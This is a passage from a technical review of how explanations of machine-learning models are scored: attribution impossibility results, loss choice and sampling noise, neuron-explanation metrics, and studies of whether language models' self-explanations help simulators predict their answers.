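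Poorly chosen pairs can hide a feature's effect completely. Han and colleagues give the example of a model built from sine waves. If a feature's wave is zero at both x₀ and 0, resetting the feature to zero does not change the output, even though the output rises and falls between those two values.

### Attributions and small changes

Integrated gradients and SHAP compare x with reference inputs that may be far away, but readers often use them to guess what a small change to x would do. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such guesses can be no better than random. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models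 are the sums of its attributions for each model.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose that a lender's risk score depends only on debt, that the applicant has a debt of 50, and that the reference input is a debt of 0. Compare two possible models:

- Model P: the score equals the debt.
- Model Q: the score rises steadily from 0 to 60 as debt goes from 0 to 40, then falls by 1 for each further unit of debt.

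Both models give the applicant a score of 50 and the reference a score of 0, so a complete method must give debt an attribution of +50 in both cases. But one more unit of debt raises the score in model P and lowers it in model Q. The attribution is a true contrastive claim about debts of 50 and 0, but the reader cannot infer from it which way the score moves near 50.

The theorem extends this construction to many features and to any rule for reading the attributions. It assumes that the reader is asking only about the model's behaviour near x, while some of the reference inputs lie further away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave the same near x but differently elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this last condition easy for neural networks to satisfy.

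A rule can turn attributions into a yes-or-no answer, such as "yes, the score rises with debt near x". Its sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when the true answer is no. Under these assumptions, the two add up to at most 1 for any such rule in the worst case over the possible models. Someone who ignored the attributions and said "yes" 70% of the time would do as well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

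The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models in a rich class, but attributions can still work for some of them. They work for the loan formula because the effects of its features add up. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Wherever the slope isn't zero, the gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A single run with a debt of 51 would distinguish P from Q.

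Bilodeau and colleagues fix the neighbourhood that the reader cares about and show that the explanation may be uninformative even there. In this respect, their result is stronger than the theorem by Han and colleagues, who fix the explanation first and then look for a neighbourhood where it fails.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) reply that SHAP can answer such questions under the right conditions. They treat SHAP values as functions over all inputs instead of numbers at one input. With a debt of 51, the attribution would be 51 in model P and 49 in model Q, so a reader with both attributions could tell the models apart. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP succeeds on every question about a class of models if and only if those models have no feature interactions. This condition is hard to meet because their definition of an interaction includes overlapping information in correlated features.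 Part of the original point still holds, because the reader needs explanations at several inputs, and running the model at those inputs would have revealed the same difference.

Enouen and Liu propose checking whether SHAP suits a data set by training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data as the original model. They consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set if the additive model is as accurate as the original, and advise caution if it is less accurate. They found a large gap in accuracy when classifying photographs of birds. Passing the check does not guarantee that SHAP will succeed, because another of their theorems shows that, when features are correlated, an additive model can represent some functions that do not meet their condition for SHAP's success.

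*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Bilodeau and colleagues. It finds that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a model unless one can assume that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable near the input. In the debt example, a guarantee that the score never falls as debt rises would rule out model Q, but the reader would then be relying on the guarantee as well as the attribution.

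### Outcomes and effects in causal inference

Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments have a similar problem. They train an outcome model to predict how a patient will fare with and without a treatment, and estimate the treatment's effect as the difference between the two predictions. Error in the predicted outcomes corresponds to single-point error, and error in the predicted effect corresponds to contrastive error. Unlike someone testing an explanation of a model, these researchers never observe the true difference for one person, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not.

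The same factor of four appears in this literature. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) proves that the mean squared error of the effect is at most twice the error on the outcomes that happened plus twice the error on those that did not, minus a term for random noise. Without noise, this bound is four times the average of the two errors. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023) state in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* that the two sides of a closely related bound are equal when the errors with and without treatment have the same size. The errors must also have opposite signs, because errors of the same size and sign cancel, as A's do, leaving no error in the effect.

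*How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) simulates a treatment that reduces deaths among very ill patients but has little effect on healthier ones. A random forest predicted the probability of death better than a linear model did, but estimated the treatment's effect less accurately. Few of the very ill patients in the data had gone untreated, and the forest's errors differed between treated and untreated patients. The linear model fitted the data less closely but gave more sensible predictions where there was little data.

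Doutreligne and Varoquaux also tested how to choose among many outcome models when the true effect is unavailable, using simulations in which they knew it. One of their criteria, the R-risk, is the average of

((y − m(x)) − (t − p(x)) × τ(x))²

Here y is the patient's outcome, m(x) is the average outcome of similar patients, t is 1 for a treated patient and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of treatment, and τ(x) is the effect that the outcome model predicts. The outcome model enters this formula only through τ(x), so adding a constant to all its predictions doesn't change the score. In simulations where treated and untreated patients were similar, choosing a model by the R-risk led to an error in the effect about 1% above that of the best available model, compared with 10% above when choosing by ordinary squared error on outcomes. Both criteria were applied to the same predictors, and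 the results show that using the wrong one can moderately increase the error. The gap was smaller on two data sets with real patient characteristics and simulated treatments or outcomes, where the excess error was 0.1% and 0.05% with the R-risk and 1% on both with squared error.

The problem can be much worse when most of the variation lies between people. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) considers economists who predict people's consumption from mobile phone records, then use the predictions to measure the effect of cash payments. A predictor could do well by learning who lives in a wealthy area, but a payment does not move anyone to a different area, so its predictions would show no effect. In Reich's simulations, the standard deviation is 1,400 for stable differences between people and 600 for changes over time. A predictor that captured all of the stable differences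 and none of the changes would have an R-squared of about 0.84, but would entirely miss a treatment that raised consumption by 200.

Reich suggests checking whether the predictor tracks changes in the same person between two dates. This contrastive test uses each person as their own reference and would immediately expose a predictor that misses these changes. The suggestion assumes that natural changes over time are similar enough to the changes a treatment causes, which they may not be.

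Someone who only has to decide whether to treat a patient needs to know the sign of the effect more than its size. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2020) describes a model that has smaller outcome errors but leads to the worse choice because it ranks two treatments in the wrong order, much as B ranks applicant b below a. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) adds that a model with poor estimates of the effect itself may still lead to good treatment choices.

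## When squared error suits continuous predictions

Most of the scores for the loan explanations have used squared error, but Wolf and colleagues mention both absolute error and squared error as common choices for numerical outputs and do not say when to prefer either. When a reader has to predict several outputs with one number, the best number depends on the loss, and the difference can grow when the reader subtracts one prediction from another.

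### Means and medians

"Low-income applicants score about 65" is a single prediction for both c and d, and a prediction about a language model may have to cover many runs of the same prompt. If the outputs covered by one prediction are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, their mean is 2 and their median is 0.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |

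For any set of outputs, predicting the mean gives the lowest average squared error. If the outputs y have mean μ, the average of (y − p)² for a prediction p is Var(y) + (μ − p)², by the same algebra that splits an explanation's error into bias and variance. Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero when p = μ. In the example, the variance is 16, and predicting 0 adds 2² = 4.

The median minimises total absolute error. Raising the prediction p slightly moves it closer to every output above it and further from every output at or below it, by the same amount. This lowers the total error only if more than half of the outputs lie above p. In the example, four of the five outputs are 0, so any prediction above 0 has a larger total error than a prediction of 0.

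Gneiting calls a loss "consistent" for the mean if predicting the mean minimises the expected loss for every distribution of outputs. Squared error is not the only such loss. According to a theorem that Savage published in 1971, the smooth losses that are consistent for the mean all have the form

loss(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p) × (y − p)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. The loss is the gap at y between φ and the straight line that touches φ at p. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error, and another choice gives log loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Savage also showed that, apart from multiplying by a constant, squared error is the only loss of this form that depends on p − y alone. An evaluator who wants the mean as the target, and wants a 12-point error to cost the same whether the true difference is 10 or 40, therefore has to use squared error.

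A loss that doesn't match the quantity being predicted can make an ignorant forecaster look better than an informed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true mean for each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). Predicting each day's median, which was less than half the mean, would have lowered the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86.

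The same thing can happen with real data. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a paper on infectious diseases, describes a naive method that beat a statistical model at one-step-ahead forecasting under both absolute error and absolute percentage error. The paper credits Gneiting with the point that such a model's forecasts are optimal under squared error but not necessarily under other losses.

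Percentage errors favour low predictions. If an output is equally likely to be 1 or 10, predicting the mean of 5.5 gives an average absolute percentage error of about 248%, while predicting 1 gives 45%. Percentage error is also undefined when the true value is zero, as a model's refusal rate sometimes is.

*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) recommends either announcing the loss in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and using a loss that is consistent for it. This advice also applies to simulators. If an evaluator asks a language model "What will the output be?", it may answer with the most common output, and squared error would then penalise it for not giving the mean, which the evaluator didn't ask for. This problem doesn't arise if the model being explained always gives the same output for an input and the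 reader predicts each input separately. The mean and the median are then the same number, so squared and absolute error agree about which explanation is perfect, although they may still rank imperfect explanations differently.

### Normally distributed errors

Another argument for squared error comes from probability theory. Suppose that each output equals the prediction plus random noise, and that the noise has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The log loss is then

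−log p(y) = (y − p)² / (2σ²) + log(σ√(2π))

If σ is the same for every input, the last term is a constant and the first is squared error times a constant, so log loss and squared error rank predictions in the same order. If σ varies, log loss divides each squared error by that input's σ², so an error on a noisy input adds less to the loss than an equal error on a less noisy one. Noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives absolute error instead of squared error.

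The noise in a measured refusal rate depends on the true rate. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.05 if the true rate is 0.5, and about 0.01 if the true rate is 0.01. An error of 0.05 is therefore one standard deviation for the first prompt and about five for the second, but unweighted squared error penalises both equally. Predicting the true rate still minimises the expected squared error for each prompt, because the argument about means doesn't assume normal noise. To make the best use of a small number of runs, though, an evaluator could weight the squared errors or apply log loss to the individual runs.

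### Subtracting means and medians

Means have an advantage over medians for contrastive explanations, because the mean of a difference always equals the difference between the means. The same is not always true of medians. Suppose a model's output at x is equally likely to be 0, 0 or 3, and its output at x′ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 1. If the two outputs are independent, there are nine equally likely pairs, and the median of the output at x minus the output at x′ is 0. The difference between the medians is 0 − 1 = −1.

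| Output at x | Minus 0 | Minus 1 | Minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The mean output is 1 at x and 2/3 at x′. The difference between these means is 1/3, which is also the mean of the nine differences. The median output is 0 at x and 1 at x′, so the difference between the medians is −1, but the median of the nine differences is 0.

A reader who minimises absolute error at each input would predict 0 and 1. Subtracting those predictions gives a difference of −1, which has a mean absolute error of 12/9, while a prediction of no change has an error of 11/9. The best single-point predictions under absolute error can therefore do worse than the no-change baseline on the difference. This cannot happen under squared error, because subtracting the best predictions at the two inputs always gives the best prediction of the difference.

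The median difference also depends on how the evaluator pairs the runs. If the paired outputs are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0), the differences are −1, −1 and 3, with a median of −1. If the pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), the differences are 0, −1 and 2, with a median of 0. The mean is 1/3 in both cases. An evaluator who reuses the same random seeds for both prompts could therefore change the target of absolute error without changing the model.

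In some cases the difference between two medians equals the median of the difference, such as when the outputs at the two inputs are independent and have symmetric distributions. But each median then equals the mean, so there is no reason to prefer the median as a target.

### When to use squared error and when not to

Squared error requires a scale on which equal gaps matter equally. If the lender charges one dollar more for each risk point, predicting 30 instead of 20 and predicting 70 instead of 60 both put the charge off by $10. If the lender just checks whether a score is above 65, only the second error changes the decision.

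Squared error also suits cases where an error twice as large is more than twice as bad. Suppose one explanation is right about three applicants and 12 points off on the fourth, while another is 5 points off on all four. The first has the lower mean absolute error, 3 against 5, but the second has the lower mean squared error, 25 against 36. A lender who can tolerate small mistakes but not a single big one would prefer the second explanation.

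Finally, squared error is suitable when the reader wants to know the mean, which is usually the case when outputs are summed. For example, multiplying a model's mean refusal rate by the number of prompts gives the expected number of refusals, while the median rate might be zero even if the model refuses thousands of prompts.

A few extreme outputs can dominate squared error. If 99 predictions are off by 1 and one is off by 100, that one accounts for 99% of the total squared error but only about half of the total absolute error. Whether this is a fault depends on why the error is large. If someone recorded an output wrongly, absolute error and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones) are safer. If the model really behaves very differently on one input in a hundred, an auditor will want the score to reflect that.

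Multiplying each squared error by the output, to emphasise high outputs, changes the target. Gneiting shows that the best prediction then becomes the mean of y² divided by the mean of y. For the outputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, this is 20 / 2 = 10, because the four zeros get no weight. The 2021 paper on extreme events instead constructs losses that emphasise a chosen range and keep the mean as their target. In Savage's formula, for example, φ could be zero for scores below 50 and (y − 50)² above. The loss is then zero if the prediction and the output are both below 50, and equals squared error if both are above. Weights that depend only on the input, like those in LIME, do not change the target for that input.

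Both losses work poorly when outputs are mostly zero. For the five outputs above, the best constant prediction under absolute error is 0, which misses the 10, and under squared error it is 2, which never occurs. It is more informative to test separately whether the reader can tell when the output is above zero and how large it is in those cases.

Squared error makes no sense for unordered classes. If a lender codes approval as 1, referral to a manager as 2 and refusal as 3, predicting a referral minimises squared error when half the outcomes are approvals and half are refusals. Log loss avoids this problem, as does zero-one loss, which is lowest when the prediction is the most common class. Squared error works if there are only two classes, because on predicted classes it is then zero-one loss times a constant.

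Squared error can also mislead a reader who only wants to rank inputs. Doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged but may greatly increase the squared error. Sign accuracy or rank correlation tests the order directly.

### Probabilities and log-odds

For models that return probabilities, the evaluator has to choose a scale, such as probability or log-odds, before using squared error. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 are equal on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale the first is about 0.4 and the second about 2.5.

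The probability scale suits someone who counts events, because each change adds 10 refusals per 100 runs. For someone who cares about proportional changes, the log-odds scale is a better fit, because the first change multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.5 and the second by about 12.

A simple contrastive explanation can be true on one scale and false on another. "Mentioning a weapon adds 10 percentage points to the refusal rate" is right for both changes, but "Mentioning a weapon multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.5" is right only for the first, since it predicts a rise from 0.01 to about 0.015 for the second. For a different model, the claim about odds could be right everywhere and the claim about percentage points wrong. Evaluators should check which scale an explanation uses before deciding that it has missed an interaction between features.

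Changing the scale also changes the mean. If one prompt has a refusal rate of 0.01 and another 0.50, the mean rate is 0.255, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 0.09. Medians do not have this problem, because the middle output stays in the middle under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs (at least for an odd number of outputs). Means have the advantage that they can be subtracted, so the choice between them is a trade-off.

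Log-odds are infinite when the measured rate is 0 or 1. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the refusal and non-refusal counts. With 30 runs, going from no refusals to one then changes the log-odds by 1.1, while going from 15 to 16 changes them by only 0.13. A squared error on this scale can therefore depend mainly on whether a rare refusal happened to occur.

Log loss is a compromise, because its target is still the true probability but it penalises errors about rare events more than squared error does. Suppose a reader predicts no change in both cases, stating 0.50 when the true rate is 0.60 and 0.01 when it is 0.11. Compared with predicting the true rate, this raises the expected squared error by 0.01 in both cases, but raises the expected log loss by 0.02 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

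### Sampling noise

Because of sampling variation, even a perfect explanation of refusal rates will have some error. If the true rate is r and the evaluator runs the prompt n times, the variance of the measured rate is r(1 − r)/n. For two prompts with true rates r and r′ and independent runs, the variances add up. If a reader predicts a difference of q, then

expected squared error = (q − (r − r′))² + r(1 − r)/n + r′(1 − r′)/n

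The last two terms are the noise floor, the lowest average squared error that any explanation can achieve. With 30 runs per prompt and a true rate of 0.5 for both, the floor is 0.25/30 + 0.25/30 = 0.0167. Its square root is about 0.13, so a reader who correctly predicts that the rates are equal will still have a root mean squared error of about 13 percentage points. For a correct prediction of a single rate, the error is about 9 points. Halving either error requires four times as many runs.

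The noise also lowers skill scores. Suppose the true rates are all near 0.5 and the true differences are all 0.1 in size. The no-change baseline has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.0167 = 0.0267, and a perfect explanation has 0.0167, so its skill score is only about 0.38. The evaluator can correct this by estimating the floor and subtracting it from both losses. For each prompt with measured rate p̂, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the measured rate's variance. This correction works because squared error separates into an explanation's own error and the noise. Absolute error does not separate this way, because noise adds a lot to the loss of an accurate prediction and almost nothing to the loss of a very inaccurate one.

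Noise causes further problems when an evaluator keeps only the pairs of prompts with the largest measured differences. Among 1,000 pairs with the same true rate of 0.5, about 50 will show a difference of more than 0.25 after 30 runs of each prompt. If the evaluator tests on those pairs, a reader who correctly predicts no change will appear to be badly wrong. Scoring predictions against new runs of the selected pairs avoids this. Errors can also arise when an evaluator compares many prompts with one reference prompt, because an error in the reference's measured rate shifts every difference by the same amount. Running the reference prompt more often reduces that error, but adding more pairs does not.

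### Scoring explanations of neurons

Several of these problems occur together in explanations of single neurons. A neuron in a language model outputs a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so their activations look more like 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 than like loan scores.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read texts along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then, as the simulator, it predicted the activations from that description. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and Anthropic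 researchers later used a similar approach for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The simulator's predictions ran from 0 to 10, a scale with no fixed relation to the neuron's actual activations, so a raw squared error would have been meaningless. Correlation avoids this problem, but it can make an explanation seem more accurate than it is. With a correlation of ρ, the best possible linear rescaling of the predictions gives an R-squared (the share of variance explained) of ρ². If the evaluator only rescales the predictions to match the mean and spread of the real activations, R-squared is 2ρ − 1, which is negative when ρ is below 0.5.

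Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the average score in one layer of GPT-2 XL was 0.147. A correlation of 0.147 explains at most about 2% of the variance. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to explain. These had an average score of 0.718, which explains at most 52% of the variance.

Papers that report explained variance directly don't always define it the same way, as a researcher who posts as StefanHex warns. Some divide the total squared error by the total variance, while others calculate a ratio for each input and average the ratios. Suppose the squared error is 1 for every input, and the squared distance from the mean output is 100 for half of the inputs and 1 for the rest. The first definition gives 98% explained and the second gives about 50%.

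Bills and colleagues' second measure was ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its next-token predictions change. They divide this by the change caused by replacing the activations with the neuron's mean, and subtract the ratio from one. The result is a skill score with the mean activation as its baseline. Its scale is meaningful because an error in the simulated activation counts only as much as it changes the model's output. But ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and the researchers mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

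A bad explanation can still have a high correlation. In its announcement of the work, also called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI acknowledged that high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had rated as best explained. Their precision was only 0.64, so in about a third of the cases where an explanation implied that the neuron would be active, it wasn't.

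Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 such measures can detect obvious mistakes. They began with the correct description of a neuron and a list of the inputs that fit it. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often it fell noticeably for real neurons in image and language models.

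| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of active inputs that fit the description) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision (share of fitting inputs that are active) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Oikarinen and colleagues passed a measure only if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and in simulations with ideal neurons. Correlation was one of five measures that passed. The failures mostly came from neurons that are rarely active, such as one with an activation of 1 on 10 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest.

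| Inputs on which the explanation predicts 1 | Accuracy | R-squared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 active inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 5 of them | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The 10 active inputs and 10 others | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.999 | 0.00 | undefined |

Accuracy hardly changes, because nearly all of the inputs are inactive and every explanation gets them right. Mean squared error has the same weakness here, since for outputs of 0 and 1 it equals one minus the accuracy. R-squared makes the mistakes visible by dividing the squared error by that of a constant prediction. It also penalises overconfidence. The broad explanation in the third row does no better than predicting that the neuron is never active, but a simulator that predicted 0.5 for each of those 20 inputs would have an R-squared of 0.50, because 0.5 is their mean activation and predicting the mean minimises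 squared error.

Rank correlation failed for a related reason, as its score depends largely on the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description. So a ranking measure that works well for loan scores can be a poor choice for outputs that are mostly zero.

The last row of the results table is for a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes texts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on this kind of sample because random texts seldom activate a neuron. In the example, a sample of the 10 active inputs and 10 random ones would include any of the broad explanation's 10 mistakes only about 1% of the time, and the explanation would otherwise appear perfect. EleutherAI, a research group, describes scoring by correlation as biased towards broad explanations. For instance, a neuron might respond to "stop" only after "don't" or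 "won't", while its explanation mentions only "stop". The results from Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the sampling causes this bias, since correlation on a uniform sample detected broad explanations almost every time. If the evaluator wants to know whether an explanation distinguishes texts that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't, the sample should include near misses, such as texts with "stop" in other contexts.

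Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They checked whether each measure scored the correct descriptions higher than the incorrect ones, where a perfect result is 1. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for correlation on top-and-random samples and 0.09 for rank correlation.

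These tests check only whether a measure can identify which inputs activate a neuron, not whether it can detect errors in the size of the activation. Correlation cannot detect an error in scale. If an explanation is meant to give the actual activations, or the difference between two of them, the evaluator also needs squared error in the neuron's own units or R-squared.

Measuring a correlation on uniformly sampled inputs takes many labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) studies importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and gives them less weight to compensate. This can reduce the number of labels needed without the bias of a top-and-random sample. The labels came from crowd workers, who sometimes make mistakes. With three workers and 180 inputs per neuron, on a budget of about $2.20 for each neuron and explanation, the expected error in the correlation was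 20% to 25%. Errors this large make it hard to choose between two similar explanations of one neuron, although averaging over many neurons would reduce them.

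## Experiments on how well explanations predict language models' answers

The explanations that language models write usually concern an answer, such as a diagnosis or a "yes", rather than a number, such as a neuron's activation. To test an explanation, researchers give it to a simulator, often another language model, and check whether the simulator predicts the explained model's answers better with the explanation than without it.

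### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output at an input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator is also given the model's output at one input, x, and predicts its output at a related input, x′. If a lender asks a simulator whether the loan model will refuse applicant d, the task is forward simulation. If the lender first tells the simulator that the model approved applicant c, who differs from d only in the missed payment, the task is counterfactual simulation.

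If a simulator knows the model's first answer and there are only two possible answers, predicting the second answer is equivalent to predicting whether the answer changes. For example, a simulator that knows the model approved c and predicts it will refuse d is predicting a change. The no-change baseline repeats the model's first answer, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both.

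*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used forward simulation to test output contrasts. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to highlight the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't favour "barking" over "crying". Yin and Neubig instead removed each word in turn and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for "barking" and "crying" fell. They also built a contrastive version of a gradient-based attribution method. Participants saw a text and two candidate next words, and chose the one they thought GPT-2 was more likely to predict. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words and compared contrastive highlights with ordinary ones and with no explanation. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive highlights significantly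 improved people's predictions. The highlights came from the same prediction people had to guess, so they might have given the answer away, although Yin and Neubig consider this less likely with highlights than with other kinds of explanation.

Counterfactual simulation reduces this risk because the explanation is about x and the question is about x′. Chen and colleagues applied it to language models' explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), using related questions that language models generated. Mayne and colleagues point out that this study measured the simulator's accuracy with explanations but not without them, so it could not show how much the explanations improved accuracy. They also repeat the study's example of a model explaining that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the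 same as a dollar bill, the simulator has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention.

### How much a model's own explanations help

Mayne and colleagues added a baseline in which the simulator doesn't see the explanation, and they took related questions from real records. Six of their seven data sets describe people, such as patients or employees. For each person, the model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Two records can form a pair if they differ in at most two features. The seventh data set consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one of two groups. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each data set, tested 18 models on all 7,000, and averaged the results over five simulators.

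| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations after which all five simulators were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

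The explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The normalised gain is a skill score that measures the proportional fall in the error rate. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rate fell from 29.0% to 18.9%, a normalised gain of 1 − 18.9/29.0, or 35%.

A higher normalised gain does not always mean more accurate predictions, because each model has its own baseline accuracy without explanations. With explanations, the simulators predicted Claude Opus 4.5's answers slightly more accurately than Gemma 3 27B's. Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower normalised gain only because the simulators also predicted its answers more accurately without explanations.

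Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. In a further test on the Qwen models, the baseline simulator saw the new question but not the model's first answer. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest gain of any model in the main test, had the highest gain of the Qwen models in this one. This small model gives nearly the same answer to every question in a data set, so a simulator that sees one answer can predict most of the others. The extra gain came from seeing that answer, not from the explanation.

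The simulators often predicted changes that did not happen. When the explained model gave the same answer twice, one simulator, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The other four simulators also made this mistake less often with the explanation. The no-change baseline never makes it, so some of the measured gain may come from explanations that merely make a simulator predict changes less often.

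With explanations, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose by 10.9 points overall and by 17.2 points on pairs with unchanged answers. By a rough calculation, if those pairs made up more than about 63% of the test, its accuracy must have fallen on the pairs where the answer changed. Reporting the two groups separately, next to the no-change baseline, would show whether accuracy fell on the changed pairs. Mayne and colleagues balanced their related questions by the true labels in the data, but balancing changed and unchanged pairs requires the model's own answers.

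In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, though a simulator relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

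Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predicted wrongly with it, even if they would also have been wrong without it. Counting only cases where simulators switched from a right prediction to a wrong one would measure the harm more directly.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models do not always answer consistently. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. This maximum gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gains from the models' explanations.

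The mean gain also varied widely between subjects: it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so simulators would have done better without its explanations.

### Where the gains come from

An explanation can help a simulator without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For example, a paragraph on why chest pain suggests heart disease may help predict the answers of any model that knows some medicine. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained.

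The rest of the gain was small but appeared in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, another model could also have supplied most of the information that helped the simulators.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with free-text answers. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with both questions in each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini predicted how three smaller models would answer the second question, with and without an explanation of their answer to the first. Giving GPT-5 mini Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

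The kind of explanation made a large difference. The table gives the range of gains over the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A short justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
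| The same kind of attribution, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewriting the attributions made them more fluent but much less useful than quoting the sentence. Step-by-step reasoning probably did well partly because it discusses the passage at length. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would not give a date. That observation is mainly about the passage, and a simulator could use it to predict any careful reader's answer.

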